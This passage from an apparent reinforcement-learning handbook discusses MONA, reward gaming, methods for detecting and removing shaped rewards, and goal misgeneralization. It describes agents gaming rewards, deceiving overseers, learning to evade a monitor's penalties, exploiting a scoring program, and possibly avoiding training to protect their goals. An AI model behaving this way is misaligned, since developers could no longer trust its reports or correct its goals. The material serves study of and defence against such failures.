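Some forms of gaming need only one step. In the programming task, the agent could write a program that recognised the expected test inputs and returned the listed answers. MONA does not discourage this, so the researchers used a penalty for long programs, which reduced the reward for such solutions.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that a single step is easier to inspect and gives an agent fewer ways to deceive its overseer. The benefit depends on how long a step is. For an agent operating a computer, a step could be one click or a day's work. Lindner recommends the longest step in which the agent could not cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people couldn't reverse. For example, a designer might judge a research agent's approach after an hour instead of its final result after a day.

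Lindner also points out that developers who train chat models on human ratings usually optimise one response at a time, which is already close to MONA. Those models are useful, so one-step training can work when a step is a complete answer, but this is much weaker evidence that it would work for projects with hundreds of dependent steps.

### Whether the agents can be capable

MONA also prevents an agent from learning good plans that its overseer does not recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, a leading professional. Experts at first thought the move was a mistake, so an overseer would probably not have approved it.

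Filan, who follows computer Go, thought this example too pessimistic. Lee considered the move seriously, and commentators found it unusual but not foolish. Some openings that Go programs discovered are better examples, because people may need to look ten moves ahead to see why they work. An overseer with time to explore the continuations might still approve these openings.

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, examined this idea before it was named MONA. He agreed that it would avoid directly reinforcing plans to gain money or influence in the real world, but he expected a very large loss of capability in advanced systems.

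Suppose an agent designing an aircraft proposes to ask a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper steel. The question may be vital, but an overseer who hasn't followed the design can't tell. The agent is trying only to earn approval, not to make the aircraft fly, so the overseer has to be able to pick out the useful question from a thousand or a million similar ones, not just find it reasonable. Byrnes thought this could require repeating much of the project. He saw the same difficulty with any step whose value lies in what the agent might find out.

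Byrnes also doubted that the method would remove long-term aims. To earn approval, a capable agent has to predict which consequences its overseer will expect, and it may come to care about those consequences itself. One-step training would reinforce these aims as long as they led to steps the overseer liked. In an unfamiliar situation, the agent might then pursue them against the overseer's wishes. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA removes only the incentive that training creates, and that an agent could acquire long-term aims in other ways.

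Lindner answers the objection about capability by saying that judging work is easier than producing it. He often recognises that a student's research proposal is excellent even though he wouldn't have thought of it himself. In an online discussion of the paper, another MONA researcher argued that the overseer's occasional mistakes needn't ruin an agent. If the overseer wrongly approves a click on a restaurant's menu when the agent should be booking a table, the overseer can approve going back at the next step. The agent would be inefficient but still useful.

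These replies work better for tasks that an overseer can follow than for the aircraft, where the overseer lacks the necessary knowledge. The agent could explain its question, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that explanations also give it more opportunity to mislead. Byrnes cautioned that his conclusions depended on assumptions about how future systems would learn, and he thought the method might have no disadvantage, or even an advantage, for the systems of 2023.

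The experiments don't settle the disagreement. MONA agents performed the intended tasks better because the researchers had deliberately built flaws into the rewards. With an accurate outcome reward, ordinary training would probably do better. The language-model tasks also had only two steps, and Lindner said the team had not achieved the realistic demonstrations it had hoped for. Filan suggested training a Go program on the forecasts of a strong amateur and measuring how far it surpassed that player. Because winning at Go is an accurate outcome reward, the experiment would directly measure how much MONA reduces capability.

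### When the cost may be worth paying

Participants in the online discussion also disagreed about whether developers should work on MONA before they need it. One critic argued that developers who noticed problems from long-term optimisation would shorten the horizon anyway, so experiments on artificial tasks would add little. The critic thought developers should work on other precautions unless MONA took almost no effort or there was decent evidence of hidden gaming with catastrophic consequences.

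One of the MONA researchers replied that developers might not recognise the cause of their problems. A coding agent could learn to leave out error checks because its programs then ran faster, and the developer might blame the later failures on bad luck. The developer would have to compare it with a MONA agent to discover that the MONA agent's code caused fewer faults. The researcher said that MONA had been about as easy to run as ordinary training, but agreed that nobody knew how much it reduced performance. A developer's first attempt would probably do badly, because designing useful approval takes practice.

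Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, because they believed developers could probably still detect gaming and correct the reward before the gaming caused catastrophic harm. They advised better monitoring first. They considered MONA most valuable when outcome measures are imperfect and developers can't reliably judge the safety of the steps an agent takes to satisfy them.

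They make an exception for cases where a developer can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. In those cases, adding the monitor's penalties to ordinary training can make matters worse, because the agent learns to avoid the violations the monitor detects and may keep committing the ones the monitor misses. The researchers compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply.

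## Detecting gaming and removing the added reward

An agent that games an added reward earns more than before, so its total reward looks like progress. Gaming also tends to appear late in training. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that early in training, outputs that score well are usually good. Further training pushes the model towards unusual outputs, where the score is a worse guide to quality. A designer therefore has to keep checking for gaming, even if the added reward tracked success at first.

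### Four checks

1. Log every part of the reward separately, along with the number of steps or tool calls in each attempt. If an agent farms keys, circles for praise or pads its reasoning, one part will rise while the outcome reward stays flat or falls. The total can hide this.

2. Measure the outcome alone on held-out tasks, which the agent never trains on, and use enough of them. Verma puts the margin of error for a success rate near 50% at 16 points either way with 36 questions and 4.4 points with 500. One of Verma's agents scored 66.7% on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA with about 36 questions, but 55.6% with 500.

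3. Read attempts in which the added reward rose and the outcome did not. Sorting failed attempts by their added reward puts the likeliest cases first, and a random sample may reveal problems the designer didn't suspect. Reading also catches errors in the outcome measure. In a sample log entry of Verma's, the agent answers a question about the capital of Burkina Faso with a sentence beginning "Ouagadougou is the capital". That is correct, but it scored 0 for exact match, which accepts only the stored answer.

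4. Train a second agent from the same starting point without the added reward, for the same number of steps, and compare the two on the held-out tasks. If the second agent does as well, the added reward is unnecessary. If it never succeeds, the reward was probably needed for exploration, though the first agent may no longer need it. Two runs with identical rewards can differ by several points, so it's worth repeating both if the budget allows.

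A designer who turns one of these checks into a penalty can no longer rely on it and will need a new one.

### A search agent that answered worse as its reward rose

Verma describes one case in detail. The account is one practitioner's report of small-scale training, and some of its comparisons are unfinished. The agent was a 4-billion-parameter language model that answered factual questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia.

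At first Verma rewarded only the final answer. The agent stopped improving after about 2,000 steps, still below a published search agent with 3 billion parameters. The reward also couldn't distinguish an agent that used what it found from one that guessed from memory and was right equally often. Verma therefore added up five terms:

- F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how far the answer's words overlap with those of the stored answer
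- a reward for grounding, which is higher when the answer's words appear in the passages the agent retrieved
- a penalty for the number of tool calls
- a penalty for repeating similar searches
- a penalty for malformed tool calls.

Under F1, a five-word answer that contains the correct one-word answer scores 0.33. The other four terms applied whether or not the answer was right.

| Step | Training reward | Exact match, held-out questions | Other signs |
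|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | 26.8% | Grounding improving |
| 1,000 | About 0.50 | 19.9% | Grounding about 88%, about one search per question |
| 1,302 | Collapsed | Poor | Overlong outputs that hit the length limit |
| 1,416 | Collapsed again | Poor | Length limit already doubled |

A designer would need nearly 300 questions in each test to tell whether a fall from 26.8% to 19.9% was due to chance. Verma first blamed the collapse on the length limit, but doubling the limit didn't help, so Verma concluded that the reward was at fault.

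A summed reward can favour a less accurate agent. Suppose an agent that answers after one search is right 20% of the time and earns 0.3 from the secondary terms. Searching further makes it right 27% of the time, but the penalties reduce the secondary terms to 0.2. The totals are 0.50 and 0.47, so training favours answering after one search. Something similar may have happened to Verma's agent, which made about one search per question although some test sets require several.

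Removing the secondary terms caused the opposite problem. When Verma trained an agent on F1 alone, it made many nearly identical searches without answering any better. An extra search occasionally helped and carried no penalty. The run collapsed, and Verma stopped it at about step 600. The earlier agent had trained on answers alone for more than 2,000 steps, so the missing terms probably weren't the only cause of the collapse.

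### Paying secondary rewards only for correct answers

Verma's repair was to multiply the secondary terms by a gate that depends on correctness:

reward = F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · (grounding − penalties)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The gate, F1 · σ(F1), is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. In the invented example, the totals become 0.24 for one search and 0.31 for searching further, so training now favours the more accurate agent. Verma chose a smooth gate over an all-or-nothing one so that the agent would still get some reward for searching well when its answer was nearly right.

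The gate also cancels the penalties when an answer is wrong, so the agent loses nothing by searching 20 times on a question it can't answer. A designer could leave the penalties outside the gate, but the agent might then learn to give up early on hard questions. The penalties also have to stay small. If they exceed the grounding reward by more than about 1.37, a perfect answer earns less than a wrong one.

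Gating can't help an agent that never succeeds. Verma warns that if F1 is close to zero on almost every attempt, the gate stays shut and the agent learns nothing from the secondary terms. Lean4AgenticRL instead gives its stage rewards when every attempt at a task fails, so the agent has something to learn from but also more opportunity to game the reward. One compromise is to reward subgoals without the gate at first and introduce it once the agent succeeds regularly.

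Verma reports that the gate stopped the gaming. But a later run without the gate did worse and didn't collapse, so the gate was probably not the only thing preventing collapse. The test of removing the grounding reward ran out of memory at about step 618, and Verma paused the test of removing the tool-call penalty at about step 250. The benchmark figures are also inconclusive, because the handbook gives the same scores, 61.1% on TriviaQA and 33.3% on another question set, for the finished agent and for a run in which Verma had changed only the description of the search tool. The case shows clearly how a sum of rewards can mislead a designer, but it is weak evidence of how much gating helps.

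### Shrinking the reward or switching it off

Once an agent succeeds regularly, the designer can try to remove the added reward. Shrinking its weight gradually gives the agent time to adjust, but the agent's incentive may not change until very late. In the key-and-door room, an agent rewarded for every pick-up has an incentive to keep picking up the key again and again until the reward per pick-up falls below about 0.018. If that reward falls linearly from 0.5 to zero, it drops below this threshold only in the last 4% of the schedule. The agent therefore needs plenty of training after the weight reaches zero.

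With GRPO, reducing the bonus's weight may do even less. When every attempt in a group has the same outcome, a tiny bonus still has its full effect until it is exactly zero.

Switching the added reward off all at once avoids this problem but can disrupt an agent that relies on a value function. Suppose the agent has been getting a single reward of 0.5 for the key and has learned to expect a return of 1.28. After the switch, a perfect attempt returns 0.83. The estimated advantage is −0.45, so training makes the right actions less likely until the value function adjusts to the lower return.

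Designers can avoid this by having the agent estimate the outcome reward and the bonus separately from the start, as in random network distillation, and later dropping the estimate for the bonus. With potential-based shaping, adding Φ(s) back to the estimates for each state s corrects them exactly. GRPO has no value function, so it doesn't need this correction.

With either method, removing the added reward while the agent still rarely succeeds leaves it little to learn from, and it may lose what it knew. Once it succeeds about 20% of the time, few groups of attempts are all failures, so it can usually learn from the outcome reward alone.

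*From Sparse to Dense* (Park, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared four reward schedules on simulated robot arms and 3D navigation: sparse throughout, dense throughout, sparse then dense, and dense then sparse. The dense reward used a potential that rose as the agent approached the goal. Agents that switched from sparse to dense had the highest success rates and needed less experience.

The researchers compare this to toddlers, who explore freely before pursuing particular goals, and to Edward Tolman's experiments with rats. Rats that had wandered through a maze without food later learned the route to food faster than rats fed there from the start.

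That result mainly concerns how quickly the agents learned. The potential left the best policy unchanged, so there was no distorted incentive to remove. This makes the result weaker evidence than it may seem against starting with a dense reward and then withdrawing it. The result also depends on the agent gaining something from the sparse phase, and in the strict room it would gain almost nothing.

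### Training a fresh student on the outcome

A designer can also keep some of what an agent learned from the dense reward and discard its policy. Khanzada and Kwon (2025) did this in *Driving Beyond Privilege*, using the CARLA driving simulator. They first trained a teacher with a dense reward that favored staying in lane, keeping up speed and making progress, and penalized collisions. The teacher learned both a policy and a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will change after each action.

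The researchers then froze the teacher and trained a student whose only reward was 1 for completing the task. They trained the student's world model to match the teacher's, but the student never imitated the teacher's actions or value estimates. It learned its own policy from scratch by practising on situations that its world model generated. The table shows success rates, averaged over three runs, on routes used in training and on new ones.

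| Agent | Lane following, training routes | Lane following, new routes | Overtaking, training routes | Overtaking, new routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, dense reward | 69.5% | 40.3% | 95.3% | 0.2% |
| Sparse reward only | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Sparse reward with hindsight replay | 66.3% | 45.5% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Student, sparse reward and teacher's world model | 92.5% | 49.5% | 93.2% | 6.2% |

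The student did much better than an agent trained on the sparse reward alone, and usually better than its teacher. Khanzada and Kwon describe a 27-fold improvement in overtaking on new routes, but the increase was only from 0.23% to 6.17%, and both agents had more than 27 collisions per kilometre. In lane following on new routes, hindsight experience replay, which used no teacher, came within four points of the student.

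The task was about overtaking, but on training routes the teacher completed an overtake in only 71% of attempts, while reaching the goal safely in 95%. In roughly a quarter of attempts, it therefore arrived without overtaking. The student completed an overtake in 93%. Training on the outcome seems to have removed this fault in the teacher's behaviour while keeping much of its knowledge.

The method requires two full training runs and can be fragile. When the researchers also gave the student hindsight replay, its success rate fell below 2% on every set of routes. The student could also inherit gaps in the teacher's world model, for instance where the dense reward had kept the teacher away from useful situations.

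### Keys and chests

A new policy is worth the extra training because removing the added reward may not change an old policy's behaviour. If an agent has learned to seek keys and every training room needs one, it will open every door and keep earning the full outcome reward, so nothing in its training discourages it from seeking keys for their own sake.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can acquire this habit without any reward for keys. Their agent moved through mazes containing keys and locked chests. The only reward came from opening a chest, which used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the agent needed every key to earn the most reward.

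The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and the detour delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of an attempt trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for the wrong goal. They suggest that the agent may have learned to seek keys partly because collecting keys is a less sparse goal than opening chests, and the two occurred together in training. The experiment had no reward for keys, so it doesn't measure what happens when a designer removes one. But if agents learn to seek keys from the outcome reward alone, rewarding them for keys first seems likely to strengthen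 the habit.

The four checks can miss this problem. Gaming usually produces a high reward and a poor outcome, but here the reward and the outcome both looked good throughout training. They would also have looked good on held-out mazes with the same mix of keys and chests.

Training on some levels where the two goals conflict can help, but the share needed varies. In CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin had always been at the end of the level, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in 2% of levels. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt the keys-and-chests task with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training mazes and 10 keys and 3 chests in the rest. With ordinary training, agents still collected too many keys unless at least about 10% of the mazes had more keys than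 chests.

Their theory explains why training can fail to correct a wrong goal that lowers the return in only a small share of levels. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the wrong goal lowers the return in 1% of training levels. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal then loses at most 0.01 on average, and training may stop before it corrects such a small loss.

To fix this, the researchers trained the agent more often on mazes with high regret, which is the difference between the best possible return and the agent's own. An agent that collects useless keys has high regret in exactly the mazes where keys are plentiful. Given the exact best return for each maze, the most flexible version of the method worked even when only 0.001% of the original mazes distinguished the two goals.

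But a designer usually has to estimate the best return. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the highest return the agent had achieved in each maze, the same version did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests. If the agent has never opened more than one of three chests, one chest counts as the best possible result, and the estimated regret for opening only one is zero. The method also assumes that the designer can generate mazes that separate the goals and that the reward is reliable in them.

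### Building cases that separate the key from the door

These experiments suggest testing any agent trained with a subgoal reward in situations where the subgoal no longer helps the agent reach the goal. In the key-and-door room, the designer could leave the door unlocked, provide three keys for one door, or start the agent with the key in its hand.

It's better to count unnecessary pick-ups than to compare returns. Suppose the door is unlocked and 10 steps away, and the key is 5 steps in the opposite direction. Going straight to the door returns 0.91, and fetching the key first returns 0.83. The agent succeeds either way, so its success rate wouldn't reveal the detour. The small difference in return also explains why training corrects the habit slowly. If 1% of training rooms are like this one, always fetching the key lowers the agent's average return by less than 0.001.

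An agent trained on the outcome alone should take the same test, because it may have the habit too. If an agent ignores the useless key in all 100 varied rooms, its true rate of fetching the key is probably below 3%.

Language-model agents need similar test cases. A search agent could get a question whose answer is already in the prompt, to see whether it searches anyway. The designer could also plant a false statement in one retrieved page and the truth in several others, to separate grounding from correctness. A coding agent could get a program that already works, to see whether it still goes through every stage that once earned a reward. If the agent fails, the designer can add such cases to its training but should hold back other kinds for the next test.

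### What a trained agent ends up pursuing

Researchers disagree about what these tests should look for. In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that training on a reward need not produce an agent that wants reward, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. An agent that fetches keys because it seeks keys gets the same reinforcement as one that fetches them because it expects a reward, so a high reward doesn't show which agent the designer has trained. Turner compares this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who mostly care about other things.

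Paul Christiano replied that training does favour one of them. For an agent that understands the world well, the rule "choose the actions I expect to be rewarded" will tend to earn more reward than "try to complete the task", because real reward signals are imperfect and the two rules sometimes conflict. Training selects for higher reward, so it should favour the first rule over time. He also thought human behaviour was weak evidence, since people are probably not pure reinforcement learners. He agreed that trained policies are unlikely to be perfect optimisers of anything, and that his argument was not a proof.

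Turner answered that an agent learns only from what it tries. In his example, an agent has always earned 1 for reaching raspberries and could now earn 100 for a blueberry at the end of a maze. If it can foresee that eating the blueberry would change what it seeks, it may stay out of the maze to protect its interest in raspberries, so training never changes that interest. Another participant objected that an agent able to predict how training would change it could also predict the larger reward, and would go for it.

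The keys-and-chests agent fits Turner's account, since it gave up reward to collect keys. The CoinRun agent complicates that account because its value function and its policy had learned different goals, neither of which was the coin. The value function gave its highest ratings to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the policy took the agent through it all 114 times the agent reached it. These were small networks with no evident understanding of how they were trained, however, and Christiano's argument concerns agents that do understand their training.

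The two accounts predict different results when a designer withdraws a reward. An agent that wants reward should stop fetching useless keys as soon as it learns that they no longer bring reward, while an agent that has come to want keys should continue until further training changes it. A designer could test which account fits a language-model agent by telling it that the bonus has ended, without training it further.

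An agent whose goal is reward could pass every test with useless keys and still be unsafe to rely on, because it would exploit faults in the outcome reward. Testing for this requires a third kind of case, in which the agent can get the recorded reward without doing the task. For example, the designer could tell a coding agent that the scoring program accepts any file with a certain name, then see whether the agent still writes the program it was asked for.
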